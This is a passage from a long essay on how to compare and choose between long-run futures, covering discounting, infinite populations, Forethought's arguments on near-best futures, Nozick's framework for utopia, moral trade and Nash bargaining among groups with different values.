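Koopmans's conditions don't determine α, and small differences in it have large effects over long periods. At a discount rate of 1.4% per period, a dollar invested now has to return about $16 after 200 periods to be worthwhile, or about $1.1 million after 1,000. At 2.7%, the figures are about $206 and $372 billion. Even at the lower rate, everyone after the thousandth period together gets less than a millionth of the total weight.

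The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible and came from a weak imagination. Koopmans would also have preferred to treat generations equally, but he accepted discounting because the alternatives conflicted with his other conditions. Arrow defended discounting on moral grounds. If an investment by the first generation would benefit every later generation forever, the undiscounted gain is infinite and justifies almost any sacrifice by the first generation. Arrow found it unacceptable to demand so much of anyone.

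Lauwers replies that this argument assumes later generations will be no worse off. In his example, people can manage a forest so that every generation has a welfare of 0.25. Alternatively, they can let it grow for n generations, who have a welfare of 0.1 each, and cut it down over the next n, who have 1 each. Every later generation then has 0. If α is 0.9862 (the 1.4% rate) and n is 57, destroying the forest has a discounted score of about 0.302, and keeping it has a score of 0.25. (Both scores are multiplied by 1 − α, so that a constant level of welfare has a score equal to that level.) Arrow's objection to extreme sacrifice is a reason to limit what we ask of the first generation, but it doesn't justify leaving infinitely many later ones with nothing.

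Discounting by date also doesn't help if infinitely many people are alive at the same time.

### Sums over growing regions

Another response is to compare running totals. Under the overtaking criterion, one future is better than another if, from some generation onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least a fixed amount. M is better than N because its lead grows by 1 every three generations. If we count outwards from person 0, L is always 1 ahead of K. The criterion satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and it gives the thousandth generation as much weight as the first. But it can't rank F against G, since neither stays ahead.

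Comparing long-run averages doesn't help with F and G, because F's average keeps swinging between about 0.91 and 0.09. It also fails to rank L above K, since both averages approach 1/2. Lauwers shows that we could complete the overtaking criterion by deciding in advance which infinite sets of dates count as decisive. F would then rank above G if the dates at which F leads form a decisive set. But again, nobody can describe the full list of decisive sets, which is called a free ultrafilter.

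Pivato argues that the best way to evaluate an infinite universe is to average welfare over growing regions of space and time. The result can depend on how the region grows. Suppose people are evenly spread out, and everyone west of some line has a welfare of 1 while everyone east of it has −1. A region that grows equally in both directions has an average of 0, while one that grows twice as fast to the west has an average of 1/3. Relativity makes this problem worse because observers moving at different speeds disagree about which events happen at the same time.

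A related approach uses hyperreal numbers, which allow infinite totals to differ in size. If K's total is the infinite number ω, L's is ω + 1. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes this as choosing the Pareto principle over full anonymity, since rearranging infinitely many lives can change the total. According to the paper, the theory needs much more work before it could apply to a physically realistic universe.

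All these methods rely on an order or a location, and critics think neither should matter morally. *Infinite utility* (2021) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that people come in no particular order. M ranks above N when we count people by date of birth, but if we counted one of M's good lives for every two of its bad ones, M would look no better than N.

### Leaving futures unranked

Lauwers concludes that any ranking we can describe has at most two of completeness, anonymity and the Pareto principle. He would rather give up completeness, because the gaps in the ranking reflect an unbiased position between generations. The philosopher Amanda Askell also accepts that some infinite worlds are incomparable, because she thinks we should care about people rather than their places in time.

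The more impartiality we insist on, the more futures this leaves unranked. With finite anonymity, we can still use the overtaking criterion to rank M above N. With permutation invariance, the swapping argument applies to any two futures in which everyone's welfare is 0 or 1 and each future is better than the other for infinitely many people. A choice that affects finitely many people may still have a clear answer, but a policy that helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others never does, even if it helps a million people for each one it harms.

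## Whether anyone could identify the best future

Even people who care about everyone equally can disagree about what makes a future good. A hedonist may want as much pleasure as possible, while an environmentalist may want humanity to leave other planets alone. A future that one considers nearly perfect may seem disastrous to the other.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one humanity could reach. They define the best feasible future as one that is better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, rather than the best conceivable one. They give this future a value of 1, and human extinction with no worthwhile successor a value of 0. A future has a value of p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise.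 A future is near-best if its value is at least 0.9, and mostly great if its value is at least 0.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test this measure on what they call common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature thrives and animals hardly suffer. Anyone who denies that this future is mostly great must accept that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't obvious the gamble is better, but they think it probably is. They add that someone can think the gamble better and still think it wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

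### How one mistake could waste most of a future

According to many moral views, a single failing already makes the present world deeply flawed. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about farm animals point to tens of billions of miserable lives. A common-sense utopia, though rich and free, could have such failings without its people noticing. It may also be far too small according to the total view. If its inhabitants own digital minds as property, they may be doing something terrible, but if they give those minds the vote, the minds may soon outnumber them and run everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on many such questions no option is safe according to every reasonable view.

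In one model, a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because one score is very low.

Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Only about 1.6% reach half that score, 0.24.

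This result depends on multiplying the five factors and on assuming they are independent. Multiplying makes sense when a failure in one respect ruins everything else, as when a society full of art and learning contains nobody who can feel anything. It makes less sense for variety, since a rather uniform future of happy people may still be very good. If we averaged the factors instead, the average future would score 0.5. Independence is also doubtful, because a society wise enough to get one question right is more likely to get the others right. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, the average value rises from 1/32 to 1/6, and about 13% of futures score at least half as much as the one-in-a-thousand future.

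### Demanding and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare ethical views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available. On a view that is linear in resources, such as the total view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to the best future, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way. If the best experiences are ten times as good as ordinary happy ones that use the same resources, a universe full of ordinary happiness has only a tenth of the value it could have had.

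Views with an upper limit on value are nearly linear in practice, and so hardly more easygoing than linear views, if the limit applies to the whole universe and the universe contains many other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and a curve looks almost straight over a short stretch. In the formula x ÷ (x + 1), for example, if x is already 1,000, a second extra unit adds 99.8% as much value as the first.

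The limit could instead apply only to humanity's own contribution. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit, and that good and bad things have separate limits of the same size. A star system's worth of suffering would then get at least halfway to the lower limit. Even if humanity filled the reachable universe with happy people, that much suffering would bring the future's value below 0.5.

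If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, small amounts of suffering matter less, and mostly great futures become much easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this view implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. It may also favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad a future can be.

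The easygoing view does have these difficulties, but Arrhenius's theorems show that every population axiology has some implication that most people find hard to accept. The easygoing view's faults make it less plausible than the total view only if they are worse than the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It also isn't clear that demanding views are more likely to be true just because there are more kinds of them.

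### Gaps and scales

The measure requires a complete ranking of gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption" in a note to *No Easy Eutopia* and leave it to later work. Suppose a future is better than a gamble with a 20% chance of the best feasible future, worse than one with a 70% chance, and unranked against everything in between. That future then has no single value, and we can't say whether it is mostly great. If the ranking has many such gaps, very different futures may all be maximal, meaning that no feasible future is better, and reaching one of them may be easier than reaching a single best future. The measure also assumes continuity, so it doesn't fit Carlson's view that some goods outrank any amount of others.

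The choice of scale matters when we aren't sure which moral view is right. Suppose three views are equally likely. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on one of them, which puts no upper limit on value, and 0.8 on the other two, which do limit it. The average is about 0.53, so this future seems mostly great. But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. If we instead assume that the difference between extinction and common-sense utopia is equally important on all three, the first view dominates the average, because on that view the best feasible future is 10,000 times as good as common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia's value then falls to about 0.0003.

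Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of unlimited views on everyday choices to less than a billionth of its previous level. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible methods give unlimited views more weight, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. Robbins doubted that we could find a common unit for the welfare of two people, and finding one for two moral theories is no easier.

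A low score can also mislead. In an online *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that a future with a tiny fraction of the maximum value may sound barren, even though all the joy and freedom in it would be real. If astronomers discovered another billion reachable galaxies, common-sense utopia would score lower on a linear view, but nobody in it would be worse off. The score is useful for judging how much humanity could gain by aiming higher, but it doesn't measure whether the people in a future have good lives.

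### Whether people would come to agree

A narrow target needn't be hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. In the sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether most people with power might come to hold the right view of what makes a future good and want to act on it.

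There are good reasons for this hope. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom, and many of their disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Over the past few centuries, people in much of the world have changed their views on slavery, democracy and the position of women, in broadly the same direction. AI advisers might one day reason about ethics better than any philosopher. People who are millions of times richer than we are may also run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on making the world better.

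Moorhouse and MacAskill answer each of these points. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while wanting very different things in the end. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some past agreement came from pressure. The US government pushed the Mormon church to give up polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many reforms also depended on protests by the victims, which animals such as chickens can't organise. As for wealth, billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, only about 6% of what a 5% return would earn them.

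These answers show that past agreement doesn't guarantee future agreement, but they don't show that people will drift apart. Whether people will agree depends partly on whether there are moral facts for them to find. If there are, people who can recognize the same facts may end up with closer views than they started with.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that agreement is more likely if realism is true, but they expect the moral truth to be strange and perhaps unwelcome. If believing a moral claim always gives people some motivation to act on it, they may avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may believe the truth and ignore it, like the many people who think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

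Anti-realists deny that there are objective facts about which future is best. On the simplest version of this view, a future is better by someone's standards if that person prefers it, and people prefer different futures. On a more refined version, it is better by their standards if they would prefer it after ideal reflection. But people would start from different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is and which possible experience has the most of it.

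The argument about realism is weaker than the one about anti-realism, because people can avoid a persuasive moral argument only if they know roughly which arguments to avoid, and they would have to keep their children away from them too. The argument about anti-realism affects more than the prospects for agreement. If each person's ideal preferences pick out a different future, then "the best future" refers to something different for each person, and there is no single future for everyone to identify.

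MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the arguments for agreement and compromise, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further thought. These figures are his personal judgement of an average. An expected value of 7%, for example, could describe a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of a worthless one, or the certainty of a future 7% as good as the best. He and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who disagree than in everyone coming to share one view.

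### Learning what is good by living

In a 2026 essay against the Saturation View, the Cosmos Institute argues that no theorist can work out the best future. It starts from the "experiments in living" that Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859), and adds that much of what people learn by trying different ways of living is scattered among craftsmen, traders and families, who couldn't write it all down for a planner.

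The Cosmos Institute also quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that if human knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Popper used this argument against people who claimed to predict the course of history. The institute applies it to values, since the people who will discover new things worth wanting haven't been born yet.

Ranking two complete futures doesn't require predicting which will happen, so Popper's original argument doesn't rule it out. But it does require knowing how well the lives in each future go, and we may not be able to judge that from a description if nobody has ever lived in a similar way. This is a strong reason to distrust any detailed plan for the best future, but not a reason to think that no future is best. If people learn from experiments in living which lives are good, some lives must be better than others, at least for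 the people living them.

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), raised a related problem for anyone who steers by a picture of a perfect society. We understand societies similar to our own reasonably well, but the ideal is usually very different, so we know least about the place we are heading for. In a later article, Gaus (2018) imagined a society that can run each of four areas of life by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote. This gives 81 possible arrangements. A democratic socialist might score some of them for justice as follows:

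| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present society | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| First reform | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Second reform | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

The first reform makes society more like the ideal but less just, because the rich can use their money to influence votes about public goods. The second makes it more just but, in this socialist's opinion, less like the ideal, because it puts experts in charge of incomes. We have to choose between a fairly reliable improvement now and progress towards an ideal whose score of 100 is little more than a guess. If institutions didn't affect each other's results, we could avoid this choice by improving them one at a time. Gaus argued that the choice is almost certain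 to arise in complex societies, and that people will revise their picture of the ideal as they get closer to it.

Gaus also thought that disagreement could help. Someone else might see bureaucratic control of incomes as a step towards democratic control, in which case the second reform leads towards the ideal after all. But people whose outlooks differ too much may dismiss each other as lunatics, so he favoured an "Open Society" in which ideas can spread through people with views in between.

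### Doing without a picture of the best future

Sen compared the search for justice to mountain climbing, noting that we can tell which of two peaks is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. The philosopher John Simmons replied that a climber who only goes up may get stuck on a minor peak. Wiens (2017) reviews this exchange in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*. He also thinks Gaus's Open Society resembles the ideals Gaus rejects, and that pursuing it could also prevent improvements in justice.

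One reader, who mentions Gaus in the discussion thread with Moorhouse, accepts that near-best futures are rare but would still rather improve society from where it is now. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves estimate that people who aim for a near-best future will probably miss it. This is a good argument for the reader's approach if small improvements don't prevent much better futures later. If they do, the reader has to weigh a reliable gain against a small chance of a far larger one, which requires ranking the futures.

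In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill replies to the objection. He agrees that plans for a perfect society have a bad record, since most past utopias look horrible to us now. But he doubts that solving the most urgent problems one by one, as Popper recommended, is enough. When we face many large problems at once, we have to choose which to solve first. For example, we could speed up AI research to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and security. If nobody compares where these choices lead, markets and rivalry between states will determine what happens.

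His alternative is to aim for a society that is well placed to find out what is best. A teenager with no idea what career to choose can still benefit from a good education. Similarly, a society can seek peace, scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe, and keep many options open. This is close to what Mill wanted, and the Cosmos Institute itself accepts that some futures are much better than others. But this goal isn't neutral either. Someone who thinks that settling other planets would be a catastrophe has a reason to close off that option now, while that is still possible.

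### Whose views count

If we can't trust any one theorist to identify the best future, we might combine everyone's views instead. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals to design AI systems that act on society's combined ethical views. In one, from 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and then act on that. Baum argues that the designers must first decide whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the process of combining views, because its results depend on them. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

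About a quarter of all people are under 15, and most elections exclude them. People not yet born may vastly outnumber everyone alive, and they have no say unless the designers give them one. Including animals could change how farms treat them. If AI systems count as well, a group of them could win any vote by making enough copies of itself. But Baum compares excluding them for that reason alone to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority.

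Finding out what people think is no simpler. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the yearly rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a gain a century from now counts almost 490 times as much as the same gain today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how the rates were measured. Observing people and questioning them can also give different results, since a person may drive fast while believing that everyone should drive slowly to protect the environment. Cows and future people can't tell us what they think, so somebody has to guess.

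Yudkowsky's proposal avoids some of these inconsistencies by using the views people would hold after long reflection. But Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the conclusion that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks reflection made Benatar's views worse. Knutsson would disagree, and we can't tell who is right without some independent view about which futures are good.

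Baum describes another problem with combining people's views, besides the cycles that Condorcet found. Some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is always wrong, and another thinks restricting how people drive is always wrong, both views may have infinite weight in opposite directions. The designers can cap the weight of any one view, but this would misrepresent what both people believe.

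Someone who starts from an ethical theory instead of public opinion faces many of the same decisions. Utilitarians also have to decide whether future people and AI systems count, and how much. Baum thinks these decisions can matter more than whether anyone consults the public. For example, a pollster who counts future generations may recommend much the same future as a utilitarian who also counts them, and a very different one from a pollster who doesn't.

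## Letting groups live apart or bargain

Voting, adding up welfare and polling people about ethics all produce one choice for everybody. Groups could instead live in different ways within the same future, or negotiate over which future to bring about. Neither requires anyone to rank every future, but both depend heavily on what each group can do on its own.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick began his account of utopia with a thought experiment. You imagine any world you would like to live in, with any inhabitants you like. The inhabitants can do the same, and anyone who prefers a world they have imagined can move there. Nozick called a world that some of its inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin". A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that they would rather live in and think would last.

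A world is stable only if no set of its inhabitants would all gain by leaving together. Economists say that such an arrangement is in the core. A world ruled by an absolute monarch is not stable, because the subjects would be better off in the same world without the monarch. Suppose groups A, B and C share a world with the welfare levels of future X (100, 1 and 25). If B and C could have 10 and 30 in a world of their own, they will leave unless A offers better terms.

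Nozick thought that worlds would compete for members as firms compete for workers. Each person would then receive roughly what their presence was worth to the others, unless everyone in that world accepted a different rule, such as equal shares. This disadvantages people who burden others more than they help, because they may leave any world but few worlds have a reason to admit them.

He also admitted that there might be no stable worlds. If each person's welfare equals the number of people in their world, for example, everyone in a world of 100 will leave for a world of 200, and so on without end.

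### From imagined worlds to real communities

According to Nozick, the nearest real equivalent to creating worlds by imagining them is a wide range of communities that people can start, join if the members will have them, and leave when they wish. He called this arrangement the framework and identified it with a minimal state, one that protects people's rights and does little else. The communities themselves needn't be libertarian. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) mentions communes, religious communities and the Amish, who do without electricity. All are acceptable as long as nobody has to join or stay.

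Nozick thought the framework would be useful even if people were alike enough for one kind of society to be best for everyone. He thought they would be more likely to find that society by trying many kinds and abandoning the failures than by designing it in advance.

Bader considers a community a utopia for its members if none of them would rather be in another community that they think would last. People staying is evidence of this only if nobody forces them to stay and they would lose nothing by leaving. Suppose a family has a welfare of 30 where it is and would have 45 in another community, but would lose 20 in the move through lost work and friendships. It will stay, although the other community suits it better. People may also stay because their community keeps them ignorant of the alternatives.

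Bader concludes that a more extensive state might get closer to utopia by making it cheaper to move. But funding this with taxes would violate the property rights that Nozick defends in the rest of his book. The two parts of the book also conflict over contracts. Nozick's theory of rights allows a community to hold people to a promise to stay, but someone who has changed their mind and can't leave is no longer in the community that is best for them.

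Children are a harder case because parents and teachers have some power to shape what they want. In the thought experiment, you may not design inhabitants in a way that you know will make them want to stay, since you could then fill your world with willing slaves. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents, on grounds of religious freedom, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A child brought up this way may leave as an adult, but will have fewer qualifications for life elsewhere. Bader points out that the test of utopia depends only on what people want now, so a community could pass it by brainwashing its members, or even by killing those who were dissatisfied. To rule out the killing, Nozick has to rely on his theory of rights rather than his argument about utopia.

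Moving away also doesn't help when one community's actions affect all the others. Real communities share rivers and an atmosphere, unlike imagined worlds, which can harm each other only by attracting each other's inhabitants. Nozick accepted that real communities would need some way to settle disputes. But the planet's temperature affects every community, so the groups have to decide together how warm it should be, and they face the problems of voting and aggregation again.

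People also care about how others live. Bader argues that the framework can satisfy everyone's wishes only for their own community, because wishes about other communities often conflict. A community that wants to convert its neighbours by force is allowed to exist, but not to act on that wish.

The framework offers even less to animals. Nozick gave the power to leave only to "rational" creatures, by which he meant beings with the same full rights as humans. A hen has no such power, so a community in which every person is content may contain any number of factory farms. People who object can live among vegetarians, but this doesn't help the hens in other communities. To help those hens without force, they would have to persuade the farmers or bargain with them.

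### Moral trade

In a moral trade, each party thinks the exchange makes the world better by its own moral view. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) describes a trade between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul eats meat but gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to his cause. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they consider much more important.

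People with opposite views can trade too. Suppose one person is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it. If both think well of Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead. Ord shows that they needn't agree about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each sees the two donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side. Both will then accept the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

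Such trades are rare, partly because they require a lot of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping his promise, which she could check from time to time. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. A trade that both parties welcome may still make the world worse in someone else's view.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) applies the idea to the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. In his example, the two groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will control everything. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so the expected value for each is 50.

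They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The ecologists would keep some of every species, along with lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. If each side considers this deal 60% as good as winning, both get that value for certain instead of an expected 50%. Both sides gain because they care most about different things.

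Overconfidence can prevent such a deal. Tomasik represents the possible compromises with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists get w. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, neither will accept less than 70. But when the welfarists get 70, the ecologists get only 51, so they will race even though some compromises would be better for both sides than an even chance of winning.

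### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a trade between people who want a common-sense utopia and people who accept the total view. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have all the other galaxies within reach, so the second would give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion. Both groups would get a future very close to the best by their own standards.

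This works because one view is easy to satisfy. For two views of each kind, the table compares an agreement with a coin toss in which the winner gets everything. The figures show what share of its best possible future each view can expect.

| The two views | Agreement | Value by agreement | Value by coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One needs a single galaxy, the other wants as many as possible | One galaxy to the first, the rest to the second | Almost 100% each | 50% each |
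| Both are linear in resources and want different things | Half each | 50% each | 50% each |
| Both are linear, but one use of resources is 90% as good as the best for each | Use everything that way | 90% each | 50% each |
| Value rises with the square of resources on both | Half each | 25% each | 50% each |

If one group values only bliss and another only wisdom, a shared use of resources might be a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But Forethought doubts that such a use will often exist for linear views, since each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. People with similar views may even find it harder to trade than people with very different ones. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. In the last row, both parties would rather gamble than share. Tomasik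 gives the example of someone who thinks that doubling the size of a happy brain quadruples its value, but he expects such views to be rare.

Trade therefore captures most of the value for views that are easy to satisfy, and for a view that is linear in resources and trades with them. It offers much less when several linear views compete for the same galaxies. Timing also matters, because people who are still fairly poor may agree to a deal that gives them health, safety and comfort. Forethought warns that once they have these, any further wishes may be linear and much harder to satisfy.

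### The Nash bargaining solution

When several agreements would benefit everyone, the parties still have to choose one. The American mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950. Each party has a fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. Leaving out any option that would put a party below its fallback, we choose the one with the largest product of gains. For our three groups, with fallbacks p, q and r, the product is

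(a − p) × (b − q) × (c − r).

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. No other available outcome should make one party better off without hurting another. The outcome should treat parties in identical positions alike. It shouldn't depend on the units used to measure each party's gains, and it shouldn't change if we remove options that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway.

When the rule is applied to X, Y and Z, its answer depends on group A's fallback. The fallbacks of B and C are zero throughout.

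| A's fallback | X | Y | Z | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,500 | 12,544 | 14,400 | Z |
| 10 | 2,250 | 9,984 | 5,400 | Y |
| 45 | 1,375 | 1,024 | A would refuse | X |

Unlike adding up welfare, the rule doesn't require us to compare B's units with anyone else's. Doubling B's numbers doubles all three products, so the choice stays the same.

But the outcome now depends heavily on the fallbacks. A's welfare in each future is the same in every row, and only what A could get without the others changes. A fallback of 3 is enough to change the chosen future from Z to Y, which raises A from 16 to 49 and lowers C from 36 to 4. With a fallback of 45, A gets its favourite future and B is left with 1. The rule divides the gains from agreement evenhandedly, but it takes the fallbacks as given, even if the groups got them unfairly.

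Tomasik accepts that compromises necessarily favour the powerful. On his curve, if the welfarists and ecologists have equal chances of winning, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists' chance rises to 80%, the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists, who want to relieve wild animals' suffering, get less because they are less likely to win, even though the animals matter just as much in both cases.

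Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery. If the numbers for X, Y and Z also represent how the groups rank gambles, and all the fallbacks are zero, the largest product comes from a lottery with about a 39% chance of X, 42% of Y and 19% of Z. The expected welfare levels are about 62, 32 and 18, and their product is over 36,000, far more than for any of the three futures alone. Each group may prefer this lottery to no agreement, but the result will still be one of the three original futures, with a 39% chance that B ends up with a welfare level of 1.

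### Threats

A party can also gain by making the others' fallbacks worse. Suppose all the fallbacks start at zero and A credibly threatens to reduce C's welfare to −1 if they don't agree. The products become 2,600 for X, 15,680 for Y and 14,800 for Z. The choice moves from Z to Y, so A gains 33 and C loses 32, although A never has to carry out the threat.

Moral concern can make people easier to threaten. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would be better without Alice. Milder versions of this problem can arise in ordinary moral trade. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects this to do limited damage, because people would stop making offers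 if they thought the offers were making things worse. This limit doesn't protect Bob, because Alice can threaten him without waiting for an offer.

Carrying out threats may use few resources and still ruin a future. Suppose that a galaxy of deliberate suffering is as bad as 100 galaxies of happiness are good. If people use 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats and fill the rest with happy lives, the total is slightly below zero. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose their resources to those who will. Laws against extortion would help, but it isn't clear that groups with very different values would all agree to them and keep them.

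### Goods that everyone wants and nobody pays for

Even without threats, groups that live apart may neglect things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries. Once it exists, everyone who wants it benefits by their own standards, whether or not they helped pay for it.

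Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and any galaxy of happy civilisations at 1, whoever owns it, and doesn't care about other people's simulations.

| What people do | Value to each person |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone creates simulations of themselves | 1,000 |
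| Everyone creates happy civilisations | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone else creates civilisations and one person doesn't | 1,000,999 to that person, 999,999 to the others |

If everyone cooperates, the future is a thousand times better by each person's standards than if no one does. But each person would do slightly better still by leaving the work to others. If everyone reasons this way, no one cooperates, and each person gets a future worth 1,000 to them instead of 1,000,000.

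A voluntary contract doesn't reliably solve the problem. If it takes effect only when all million people sign, nobody can gain by refusing, but one stubborn or confused person can stop the whole project. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't contribute. Forethought also raises the possibility that people who expect to be offered such a contract might alter their own minds so that they no longer care about the good, and then nobody would ask them to contribute.

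Governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone. In Nozick's framework, a community may tax its own members, but those who leave to avoid the tax will still have the satisfaction of knowing that the good exists. This is a serious objection to the framework. Forethought argues against dividing the future into millions of independent communities. It tentatively concludes that power should be widely shared, but that people should keep governments that can tax them for goods they vote for.

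The case for taxation depends on what people want. Many donors today seem to give a fixed share of their income no matter what the money achieves, and cooperation wouldn't lead such people to give more. People may also cooperate to produce something bad, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers. And they may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. For example, someone who values benefits to their nation 100 times as much as benefits to humanity would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

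### Speaking for those who cannot bargain

Animals and future people can't make offers or refuse them. If group C is a species left out of the negotiations, the products for A and B alone are 100 for X, 3,136 for Y and 400 for Z. A and B choose Y, which leaves C with 4 instead of the 36 it would have had in Z.

One remedy is for others to bargain on C's behalf. Victoria already does this for farm animals when she trades with Paul. Forethought suggests that even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority who do care could pay the rest to treat them well, as long as good treatment is cheap. But what the animals or digital minds get then depends on how many people care about them and how rich those people are.

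A stronger remedy is to give C a representative with the same power to refuse an agreement as A and B have. If all the fallbacks are zero, the choice is Z again. Few real representatives have that much power. For example, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, a post filled since 2016, can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions.

Under the Nash rule, a hen's representative wouldn't need to know how a hen's welfare compares with a person's, because the units used to measure each one's welfare don't affect the result. But someone would have to decide on the hen's fallback. If farmers may do as they like when there is no agreement, her fallback is a cage, which weakens her position just as A's threat weakened C's. Making her fallback a world without farming would settle much of the dispute before the bargaining began. For future people, we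 would have to decide whether never existing counts as a fallback.

The agreement also depends on the number of representatives. If B had two representatives and each counted B's gain separately, the products with zero fallbacks would be 2,500, 802,816 and 360,000, and Y would replace Z as the agreement. Giving all insects one representative would therefore lead to a different agreement than giving each species of beetle its own.

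It may also be unclear who should represent a group. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists could both claim to speak for wild animals. The ecologists would defend a future with wolves, and the welfarists might ask for one without them. To choose between them, we would first have to judge which future is better for the animals.
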